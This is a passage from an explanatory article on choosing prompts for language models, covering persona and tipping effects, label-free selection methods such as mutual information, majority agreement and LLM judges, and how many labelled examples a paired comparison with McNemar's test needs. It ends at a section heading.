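Offering the model money seems to do very little. *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (Cohen, 2024) describes experiments by Abel Salinas and Fred Morstatter on 11 classification tasks. Telling the model it would get no tip, or a tip of up to $1,000, for a perfect answer had no substantial effect on accuracy. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers.

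Personas, such as "You are an expert in math", have a somewhat better record. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details about the persona lowered performance by almost 30 points in some cases. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) summarises other research as showing that personas can have small, uneven and hard-to-predict effects on accuracy, with losses on tasks that require recalling facts. The same persona can also have opposite effects on models in the same family. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which gives children's cognitive tests to models that read images, an expert system prompt raised InternVL 8B's score on one reasoning task by 12.7 points but lowered the smaller InternVL 2B's score by 20.3 points.

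Advice about reasoning has similar problems. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* retests techniques such as emotional appeals and repeating the question on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and concludes that their reported benefits do not replicate reliably. Wording matters even when two phrases express the same advice. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) cites two earlier papers that compared "Let's think step by step" with a longer version beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way". The shorter phrase did better in one paper and the longer phrase did better in the other.

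### Do better prompts also vary less?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that high-scoring, stable instructions contain more specialist terms and explicit directives such as "compare and contrast". If good prompts do share a recognisable vocabulary, it might be possible to pick them by reading. The researchers took 12,000 instructions, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, and gave all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, to Qwen-plus. An LLM judge, Grok-4-fast, scored every reply from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score across their 11 versions also had a lower standard deviation, and a straight line accounted for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law of prompt stability.

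The law compares instructions for different tasks, so it doesn't show that a better prompt for one task is more stable than a worse one. Easy tasks may simply produce scores that are both high and consistent. The link between average score and stability is also partly arithmetic. If all 11 versions of an instruction score 90, the standard deviation is zero. If one of them fails and scores 35, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. Occasional failures therefore produce the pattern whatever the vocabulary. The versions were also harsher than ordinary paraphrases, since some added typos, vague conditions or unrelated background.

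A second experiment is more informative because it changed the prompts. An automated agent added specialist terms and explicit directives to instructions for six kinds of task, with 2,000 samples for each. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell on all six. The average score rose on four, for example from 73.5 to 80.3 on logic puzzles, but fell from 78.9 to 72.6 on creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 on health questions.

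Some of the added stability comes from asking for something narrower. In one example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list was revised to name the QuickSort algorithm, which produces more uniform answers. The revision may be an improvement, but it changes the task. Someone reading the revised health prompts would probably have expected them to score higher, since they look more precise.

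### What reading can rule out

The case for careful writing is strong when a prompt leaves out information the model needs. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments, GPT-5.4 did far better on one task with the full codebook than with a one-line description of the categories. A human annotator given only the one-line description would have had trouble too, so a reader could have seen the problem without any labels. A reader can also see when a prompt contradicts itself or buries the task in irrelevant detail. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found irrelevant detail harmful even in a persona.

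Stating the form of the answer also usually helps. Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored lower when the prompt dropped its instruction on how to phrase the answer. But across the 11 tasks Salinas and Morstatter tested, prompts with no specified format had the highest overall accuracy, one percentage point above the other variations, and asking for XML lowered accuracy by a few points. A developer whose software needs a fixed format still has to ask for one, but can't assume that doing so will improve accuracy.

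Suppose the shop has a third candidate, Template C, which reads "What do you make of this review?" Anyone can reject it just by reading it, because it names no categories and the model might reply with a paragraph about batteries instead of a label. Templates A and B both name the categories and show where the answer goes, and reading them doesn't show which one will get the model to label more reviews correctly.

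## What unlabelled outputs can and cannot show about prompts

How often Templates A and B disagree on unlabelled reviews limits how far apart their accuracies can be, but it doesn't show which is more accurate. Researchers have devised several ways of guessing the better prompt from outputs alone, but each relies on an assumption that the outputs can't confirm.

### The disagreement bound

For any input, both templates are right, both are wrong, only A is right, or only B is right. Let r be the share of inputs that both get right, b the share that only A gets right, and c the share that only B gets right. Then

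accuracy of A = r + b

accuracy of B = r + c

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = b − c

The inputs that both templates get right cancel out. An input can count towards b or c only if the two answers differ, because identical answers are either both right or both wrong. So b + c can't exceed the disagreement rate d, and

−d ≤ accuracy of A − accuracy of B ≤ d

Suppose the templates give the same label to 880 of 1,000 reviews and different labels to the other 120. With only two possible labels, exactly one template is right whenever they differ. The table shows the case where both are right on 800 of the 880 reviews they agree on.

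| Disagreements that A gets right | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 92% | 80% | +12 points |
| 70 | 87% | 85% | +2 points |
| 60 | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| 0 | 80% | 92% | −12 points |

The outputs are identical in all four rows, so analysing them gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The figure of 800 is also a guess, because both templates could be wrong on any number of the 880. If a task has more than two options, both templates can be wrong when they disagree, which can only make the gap smaller.

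The bound is useful when disagreements are rare. If the templates differed on only 8 of the 1,000 reviews, their accuracy on the full set could differ by at most 0.8 points, and the shop might decide not to spend more time choosing between them. The 120 disagreements also mean that the templates can't both be more than 94% accurate, because at least one of them must be wrong on 60 or more reviews.

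Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, works out which scores are possible given a pattern of answers. Two experts who disagree on a test can't both be perfect, but if they agree on every question, any score is possible, including zero for both. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each judged 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the first reply, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel used only the number of times each judge gave each verdict to show that at least one judge must have scored below about 46% on at least one of the three categories. The calculation couldn't identify which judge or which category. Human labels showed that the lowest score was about 14%, for GPT-4 on ties.

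A substitute for the missing labels doesn't remove the uncertainty unless someone knows where the substitute is wrong. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives the example of an answer key that is right on 90% of items. A classifier that matches this key 90% of the time could be perfect, if it differs from the key exactly where the key is wrong. It could also be only 80% accurate, if it repeats every error in the key and makes as many of its own where the key is right. The methods below all use substitutes, such as the model's confidence, the majority's answer or a judge's verdict, so they all have this problem.

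### Confident and varied answers

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, choose the template with the highest mutual information between inputs and answers. Mutual information measures how much the input tells you about the answer the model will give. The calculation uses entropy, which for a set of probabilities p is

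H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit when both have a probability of 50% and zero when one of them is certain. The score of a template is

mutual information = H(average of P(y | x) over all inputs) − average of H(P(y | x)) over all inputs

The first term is large if the template produces varied answers across the batch, and the second is small if the model is confident about each input. The table gives the entropies, in bits, for three templates on a batch of reviews.

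| What the model does | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of "negative" on half the reviews, 90% sure of "positive" on the rest | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 60% sure of "negative" on half, 60% sure of "positive" on the rest | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 95% sure of "positive" on every review | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The last template ignores the review, so it rightly gets a low score. But the score doesn't depend on the correct answers. Suppose we swap the first template's two probabilities on every review, so that 90% "negative" becomes 90% "positive". Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which answer each belongs to, so both terms stay the same and the mutual information is still 0.53. The template's accuracy, however, changes from a to 1 − a, so an accuracy of 86% becomes 14%.

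A complete reversal is unlikely with the words "positive" and "negative", though it could happen if a template used "1" and "0" without defining them. A more realistic risk is that the model will confidently sort the reviews by the wrong property. A template that led the model to separate reviews of cheap products from reviews of expensive ones would also have high mutual information.

Sorensen and colleagues expect the method to work because they expect the model to be calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. If the model is calibrated under every template, its average confidence in its chosen answers equals its accuracy for each one. Their evidence is indirect. Other researchers had found that large networks tend to be calibrated after about one pass through their training data, and Sorensen and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 made 1.57 passes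 on average. The argument doesn't cover models that have gone through post-training, and checking calibration directly requires labels.

They tested the method on eight datasets, writing 20 templates for each and estimating mutual information from 500 inputs. On the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, the chosen template's accuracy was on average 90% of the way from the templates' mean accuracy to that of the best template. It beat the mean on all eight datasets and was the best template on three.

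Results were less reliable for smaller models, and two datasets were difficult throughout: WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and COPA, a test of cause and effect. On WiC, even the best template reached only 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On both datasets, the largest model's result depended on a single template. Without that template, the method would have picked one with much lower accuracy.

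Sorensen and colleagues also compared the method with choosing templates by their accuracy on a few labelled examples. With very few examples, mutual information computed on the same inputs picked better templates on average than the labels did. This makes sense because two or four right-or-wrong results can hardly separate 20 templates, whereas the probabilities contain more detail. With more examples, labels often did better. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not necessarily mean high accuracy, and advise using the method only where someone knows how high mutual information has to be for safe use.

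Confidence can also be a poor guide to correctness on harder problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of only 0.07 between a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's entropy on a mathematics question and its accuracy over 64 attempts. That result compares questions, not templates, but it weakens the general case for treating confidence as a sign of correctness when a model has to reason at length.

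### Agreement with the majority

A developer with many candidate prompts can treat their most common answer as if it were the label. Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, do this in a few steps:

1. For each prompt, add up the gaps between the model's two most probable answers over all inputs. Split the prompts into a confident group and an unconfident one, and drop the unconfident group.
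2. Combine the remaining prompts' answers to each input into one pseudo-label, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities or log-probabilities.
3. Give each prompt a "pseudo accuracy", the share of inputs on which its answer matches the pseudo-label, and choose the prompt with the highest.

On CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, the 11-billion-parameter model T0 scored 80.4% with the chosen prompt, compared with an average of 70.1% over all the prompts. The gain on one of the harder inference tests was smaller, from 38.7% to 40.5%.

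Liao and colleagues explicitly assume that the pseudo-labels will be more accurate than any single prompt's answers. This would be true if the prompts were reasonably good and made their errors independently. With five such prompts, each right 80% of the time, the majority answer would be right 94% of the time. But the prompts all go to the same model, so they probably share many errors.

Suppose the shop has five templates and 100 reviews, 15 of them sarcastic ("Great, it broke on day one"). Four templates get every plain review right and every sarcastic one wrong. The fifth gets all the sarcastic reviews right but gets three plain ones wrong.

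| Template | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first four | 85% | 100% |
| The fifth | 97% | 82% |

Choosing the template that agrees most with the others rejects the best of the five here, because that template avoids a mistake the others make. The method can fail whenever most candidates make an error that the best one avoids. Errors shared by all five would not affect the choice, since they lower every template's accuracy equally.

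A majority vote among different models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more on their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Templates used with a single model have even more in common than two different models do.

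Recent models also repeat their own errors when the wording changes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from four financial datasets, with up to ten kinds of change and three versions of each. Most of the changes preserved the meaning, such as paraphrasing or reordering the options, but one kind negated the question, which changed the correct answer. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

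Highly consistent answers were still more likely to be correct. From the counts that Zhang and colleagues report, about 6% of them were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. But nearly nine in ten answers were highly consistent, so they accounted for most of the errors. Comparing answers with a second model's would not have exposed all of these errors either. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 of them, when about 45 would be expected if the models' errors were independent. Some of that excess must arise because hard questions are hard for both models. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses agreement to estimate a prompt's accuracy will overestimate it.

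*GLaPE* (2024) scores a prompt by combining agreement between prompts with agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt. In its worked example, one prompt gives the wrong answer "36" with a consistency of 70%. Other prompts that produce "36" do so much less consistently, so the average consistency for that answer is 46.7%, compared with 87.5% for the right answer, "31". GLaPE therefore lowers the first prompt's score towards 46.7%. This adjustment helps when wrong answers are unstable across prompts, but it would not lower the score for an error that the model makes consistently under all of them.

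### What independence would make possible

If errors really were independent, unlabelled outputs could reveal much more than which prompt is closest to the majority. Take a task with two answers, and suppose that prompt i is right with probability aᵢ whichever answer is correct. Two prompts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement between i and j = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

Write sᵢ for 2aᵢ − 1, which is zero for a prompt that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation then becomes

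2 × agreement − 1 = sᵢsⱼ

Three prompts have three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of inputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

s_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So s_A is either 0.8 or −0.8, and Template A is either 90% or 10% accurate. The two solutions differ by a swap of every answer, as with mutual information. It seems safe to assume a sensible template does better than guessing, which leaves 90%.

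The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. If A and B shared some errors, they might agree on 84% of inputs while A's true accuracy was still 90%. The same calculation would then put A's accuracy at about 98%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023), which studies estimates of this kind, reports that none of its experiments contained a set of classifiers with independent errors.

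### Familiar wording

Perplexity can rank prompts without using any of the model's answers. For a filled-in prompt of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The developer averages the perplexity over the inputs and keeps the template with the lowest average, assuming that a model does better with wording that resembles its training text.

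The evidence that prompts with lower perplexity work better depends heavily on the task. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) found that these prompts had higher accuracy on most of the tasks it tested, but not on AG News, where the model sorts news stories into four categories. The paper suggests that precise instructions matter more than familiar ones for that task. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-shot Classification* (2024) varied the words that stand for the answers and found no significant relationship between perplexity and accuracy in two models. Cao and colleagues found a similar result for paraphrased requests.

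*FamiCom* (2024) argues that familiarity alone isn't enough to predict performance, and that a useful measure must also account for how complex the question is. A prompt can also be familiar without specifying the task. Template C, "What do you make of this review?", may well have low perplexity even though it names no categories.

### Comparing the selectors

Most of these methods were first tested with different models, datasets and candidate prompts, so their published results aren't comparable. In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested them under the same conditions, using 13 datasets with 100 prompts each and ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters. They give detailed results for Meta's OPT 2.7B and report a similar pattern for the other models.

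They measured performance with macro F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's examples that the model finds. Macro F1 averages this over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. They divided the chosen prompt's macro F1 by that of the best prompt, which they could identify only because the datasets had labels.

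| Method | F1 as a share of the best prompt's |
|---|---|
| Global entropy, the best existing method | 87.8% |
| A new variant that picks a prompt separately for each input | 95.0% |
| Mutual information over all answer tokens, with calibrated probabilities | 96.9% |

Selecting by global entropy means counting the model's answers in each class and choosing the prompt whose answers are spread most evenly. No method was best on every dataset. On these tasks, selecting by perplexity did worse on average than picking one of the 100 prompts at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they let the input appear anywhere in the prompt, whereas Gonen and colleagues, who proposed the perplexity method, always put it at the beginning.

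Prompts chosen by local entropy also did worse than the average prompt. This method selects the prompt under which the model is least confident, while selecting by mutual information favours confidence, so the poor result is some evidence that confidence helped on these tasks.

The percentages look high partly because they are ratios to the best prompt. Global entropy chose prompts with an average F1 of 0.597, compared with 0.680 for the best prompts, a loss of about eight points. The calibrated method lost about two points, which is good for a method that uses no labels.

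Yang and colleagues also left out datasets in which one class was so common that always predicting it would score well. This was reasonable, because a method that picked a broken prompt might have looked successful by accident. But many practical tasks have this imbalance, and it undermines any method that rewards an even spread of answers. Suppose that 5% of the shop's reviews are negative. A perfect and fully confident template would have a mutual information of 0.29 bits. A template that confidently labels half of the reviews as negative would have 1 bit, the maximum, although its accuracy can't be above 55%.

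The calibration step makes a related assumption. It divides each answer's probability by that answer's average probability over all the inputs:

corrected P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) / average of P(y | x′) over all inputs x′

The new correction raised F1 for more than half of the prompts on all 13 datasets, whereas the "N/A" correction lowered it for more than half on 7 of them. But the new correction could cause errors when a class is rare. If the average probability of "negative" is 5%, a review with a 10% chance of being negative gets a ratio of 0.10/0.05 = 2 for "negative" and 0.90/0.95 = 0.95 for "positive", so the correction changes a fairly confident "positive" to "negative". Yang and colleagues report that the correction, global entropy and mutual information all perform poorly with extreme imbalance on some kinds of dataset.

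All ten models are old and small by current standards, and the study doesn't show how well these selectors would work on a model from 2026. The selectors also need output probabilities, while several newer methods avoid this by having an LLM judge read the outputs.

### Letting an LLM judge choose

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), which compares prompts in duels. Each duel runs two prompts on the same unlabelled input and shows both outputs to a judge, which picks the better one. A prompt's Copeland score is the number of other prompts it beats in more than half of their duels, and PDO selects the prompt with the highest score.

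Comparing every pair of prompts on every input would take too many judge calls. PDO therefore keeps a Beta distribution for each pair and uses a form of Thompson sampling, much like FormatSpread, to focus its calls on pairs that could still affect the result. It periodically discards the weakest prompts and has a language model write variations on the strongest. In the main experiments, it started with 20 prompts and ran 30 rounds of 25 duels.

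On multiple-choice tasks, the judge decides which answer is correct if the two differ, and compares the quality of the reasoning if they are the same. The disagreement bound implies that inputs with identical answers don't contribute to the difference in accuracy between the two prompts. A verdict on the reasoning may still be weak evidence of how the prompts will do on other inputs. In a later experiment, Wu and colleagues generally got better results when they gave these verdicts less weight.

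Averaged over ten runs, PDO beat four label-free alternatives on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The alternatives were no prompt, two standard reasoning prompts, and an earlier judge-based optimizer called SPO. Llama 3.3 70B both answered the questions and served as the judge.

To measure the effect of not having labels, Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose prompts from the same pools of candidates. On Geometric, a task about identifying shapes, the prompt chosen by the judge scored 59.8% on the test questions, while the one chosen using labels scored 71.2%. On most of the other tasks, using labels raised the score by between zero and five points, and on a few the judge's choice scored marginally higher.

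The judge's accuracy on disagreements explains much of this pattern. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer when two prompts gave different answers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Geometric | Tracking-7 | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

With Claude as the judge, PDO found better prompts on Geometric and overtook SPO, which had beaten it there.

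A short calculation shows why a judge at 59% is of so little use. Suppose Templates A and B disagree on 120 reviews, with A right on 70 and B on 50, and the judge picks the right answer with probability q. A's expected lead in the judge's verdicts is

(2q − 1) × (70 − 50)

At q = 0.87, the stronger template's lead is about 15 verdicts, and the weaker template would come out ahead about 2% of the time. At q = 0.59, the lead is less than four verdicts, and the weaker template would come out ahead about a third of the time.

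More inputs can compensate for random errors by the judge, but not for a bias towards a certain style. Suppose A and B are each right on 60 of the 120 disagreements, and the judge is biased towards A's longer explanations. It picks the right answer 95% of the time when A gives it and 60% of the time when B does. On average, A gets 81 verdicts and B gets 39, although the templates are equally accurate. Ten times as many reviews would only make the false result look more certain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PDO carries this risk, since it optimizes for the judge's verdicts rather than the task's true measure.

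They looked for such a bias in their experiments on open-ended questions, where Llama 3.3 had both guided the search and scored the results. Judges from other model families scored the same outputs against reference answers. PDO's prompts scored higher than SPO's with every judge, but the lead on a five-point scale ranged from 0.09 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ten human raters also compared 20 pairs of outputs on which Llama's scores differed, and on average they chose the output Llama had scored higher 87% of the time.

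A better judge doesn't help if the pool contains no good prompts. On two of the 16 tasks, Logical-7 and Salient, the prompt PDO chose did slightly worse than no prompt. The prompt chosen from the same pool using labels also did worse than no prompt, by less than a point. A label-free search that compares only its own candidates with one another would not reveal that its chosen prompt is worse than no prompt.

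### A newer optimizer without labels

*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts along a tree. A language model revises a prompt to produce a new one, and a judge compares the outputs of the two on five inputs. The judge compares each pair in both orders on a five-point scale, to reduce its tendency to favour the answer it sees first. After 100 revisions, a round-robin tournament on ten inputs compares the five most promising prompts.

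UPA, which stands for Unsupervised Prompt Agent, turns the tournament results into one score θ per prompt with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way of ranking players from their matches:

probability that i beats j = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The model makes comparisons from different branches of the tree consistent with one another. But the θ it estimates measures the strength of the judge's preference, which may or may not correlate with accuracy.

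UPA's prompts averaged 69.3% over five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 67.5% for PDO's and 66.3% for SPO's. The model averaged 61.6% when given only the question and the required format. UPA also beat five optimizers that use labels, the best of which averaged 66.6%. This doesn't show that labels are unhelpful, because the methods also search differently and most of the baseline figures come from an earlier paper.

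The choice of optimizer mattered less on stronger models. Peng and colleagues gave the prompts, unchanged, to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On GPT-5 the averages were 91.4% for UPA, 90.7% for PDO and 90.4% for SPO. On Claude they were 87.0%, 86.3% and 85.9%, in the same order. Scores on GPQA varied by about two points between runs, so leads this small are uncertain.

One step in UPA's ranking assumes that the errors in successive comparisons along a branch are independent. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the correlation between those errors from preferences alone, so they checked the assumption using the prompts' accuracies on the labelled test sets. They found a correlation of only 0.06, which supports the assumption on these benchmarks, but someone without labels could not have run this check.

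### When a proxy is a reasonable bet

These methods are most likely to work when the model is already fairly good at the task. Its majority answer is then usually right, its confidence is a better sign that it is right, and a judge of similar ability can recognise a correct answer. A careful reading of the candidate prompts should also confirm that none asks for the wrong thing. Selectors that reward varied answers also need classes of roughly similar size. The shop's reviews might meet all of these conditions, but a search for rare safety complaints among the same reviews would not.

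If the candidates rarely disagree, the bound guarantees that a bad pick can do little harm. When a developer has a hundred candidates and very few labels, a proxy can also help narrow them down. The results of Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may find a better shortlist than a handful of labelled examples would, and the developer can save the labels for comparing the shortlisted prompts.

Answers inferred without labels can sometimes be nearly as good as real ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models on answers that an algorithm had inferred from the models themselves. They scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.0% after training on the true answers and only 81.9% after training on majority votes from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Both sets of inferred answers were plausible substitutes for labels, and the true answers were needed to find out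 that one was about nine points better than the other.

The same applies to any proxy on a new task. Sorensen and colleagues found that mutual information worked on most of their datasets but was fragile on two, and the same Llama judge was reliable on Web of Lies but close to guessing on Geometric. In each case the researchers learned this from labels. Before relying on a consistency filter in a new domain, Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample to estimate how many errors the filter would let through. To choose between Templates A and B, the shop needs to label only the reviews on which they disagree, because the other reviews can't affect the difference between them.

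## How many labelled examples a comparison of two prompts needs

Showing which of two prompts with similar accuracy is better usually takes several hundred to a few thousand examples, although a person may have to label only a small part of them. The number depends on the difference in accuracy and on the share of discordant items, inputs that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If one prompt is much worse, a few dozen examples can be enough.

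### The uncertainty of a single score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one. For n examples drawn independently and an accuracy p, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured accuracy to 1.96 above it. If we drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the interval is about ±8 points with 100 examples and ±2.5 points with 1,000. Halving the width takes four times as many labels. Template A's score of 172 out of 200 is 86%, ±4.8 points.

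This formula is unreliable for small samples. For a prompt that gets 18 of 20 examples right, it gives an interval from 77% to 103%. For one that gets all 20 right, the interval has zero width, which would mean that 20 examples are enough to know the prompt's accuracy exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions.

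Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed score. With p for the measured accuracy and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97% for 18 correct answers out of 20, and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

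### Two prompts on the same examples

In the earlier example, Templates A and B disagreed on 120 of 1,000 reviews. Suppose the labels show that A was right on 70 of those:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 800 | 70 |
| A wrong | 50 | 80 |

Template A scores 87% and Template B 85% on the same reviews. If the scores came from two separate sets of reviews, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 1.6 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead would run from −1 to 5 points. Because the reviews are shared, an unusually hard batch would have lowered both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference.

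To take this into account, give each review a value D, which is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the difference in accuracy, Δ. D² equals 1 for a discordant item and 0 for any other, so its average is the discordant share, d. (On a task with two possible answers, d is the same as the disagreement rate. With more options it can be smaller.) A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

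variance of D = d − Δ²

standard error of the difference = √((d − Δ²)/n)

For the shop, d is 12% and Δ is 2 points, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval from −0.1 to 4.1. Pairing narrows the interval by almost a third without requiring more labelled examples. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that across 40 comparisons between language models, the paired method typically needed less than half as many questions as a formula that ignored the pairing.

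### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether two prompts could be equally accurate, and it uses only the discordant items. If the prompts are equally accurate, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either prompt.

An example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) is small enough to work out by hand. Two methods attempt the same 20 problems. Both solve 7, neither solves 4, only the new method solves 8, and only the old one solves 1. The 11 problems on which they had the same success drop out, which leaves a score of 8 to 1. The probability that nine fair coin tosses come out at least that unevenly, in either direction, is

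2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹ = 20/512 ≈ 3.9%

This probability, called the p-value, is below the conventional threshold of 5%, so the result counts as evidence that the new method is better.

The shop's discordant items split 70 to 50. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the test neither rules out nor shows that the templates are equally accurate.

With five discordant items, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 6.25%, even if one prompt wins all five, so no result can reach the threshold. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for unfair treatment, reports that about 30 discordant items are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-to-one split. A set of 50 examples contains that many only if at least 60% are discordant.

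### The sample-size formula

To plan a comparison, a developer chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, the chance of detecting a difference of that size (called the power), and the acceptable risk of a false alarm when the prompts perform equally well. The usual choices are 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

For a significant result, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

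Δ = 2.80 × √((d − Δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

The table shows the number of examples for several combinations.

| True difference | d = 5% | d = 12% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 9,400 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 2,340 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 430 | 1,040 | 1,730 |
| 5 points | 150 | 370 | 620 |
| 10 points | impossible | 90 | 150 |

One cell is impossible because of the disagreement bound, since two prompts can't differ by 10 points if only 5% of items are discordant. The smallest numbers are rough because the formula uses a normal approximation, which is poor with about ten discordant items.

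Two prompts are easier to compare when their answers rarely differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares several changes to a system that answers questions about videos. On the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain with few discordant items was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain with many. A developer can estimate d before labelling anything by running both prompts on a few hundred inputs and counting how often the answers differ. On tasks with more than two possible answers, this estimate is an upper limit on d.

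Published figures fit the table fairly well. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. In Kotawala's, where about a third of the items are discordant, separating accuracies of 65% and 60% takes 1,028. Among the 40 model comparisons, every gap above 5 points met the standard of 80% power and no gap of 2 points or less did. Three of the five common sample-size calculators that Kotawala checked return a figure for unpaired samples, and the obvious adjustment for pairing reduces it to half of what it should be.

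The formula assumes that the developer fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result after every batch of labels and stops at the first significant one has many more chances to get a false positive. Some tests allow for continuous checking, but in Kotawala's analysis of one large benchmark they roughly doubled the number of questions needed.

When a model's answers vary from run to run, repeated runs can reduce the number of questions a comparison needs. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, and by 8 points with it. If the analysis uses pairing and also averages over many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

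### Labelling only the disagreements

The shop can compare its templates on 1,040 reviews by labelling only those on which the templates disagree, because the rest can't affect the difference. If the templates disagree on 12% of the reviews, about 125 need a label, and the other 915 still count towards n.

The same shortcut works when there are more than two possible answers. A person labels every input on which the two prompts' answers differ, though inputs where both answers are wrong contribute nothing to the comparison. For free-text answers, someone first has to decide when two replies count as the same, and wrongly treating different replies as the same can hide a discordant item.

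The 125 labels give the difference in accuracy between the templates, but not the accuracy of either one. To estimate that, the shop can also label a random sample of the reviews on which the templates agree. If the shared answer is correct for 92 of 100 sampled reviews, it is correct for about 92% of the 915 agreements. Adding the number of disagreements that A got right and dividing by the total number of reviews gives an estimate of A's accuracy.

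Whoever labels the disagreements should see the review without the templates' answers. Otherwise the label may depend on which answer looks more convincing, and this would reintroduce the bias of an LLM judge.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples, or forty

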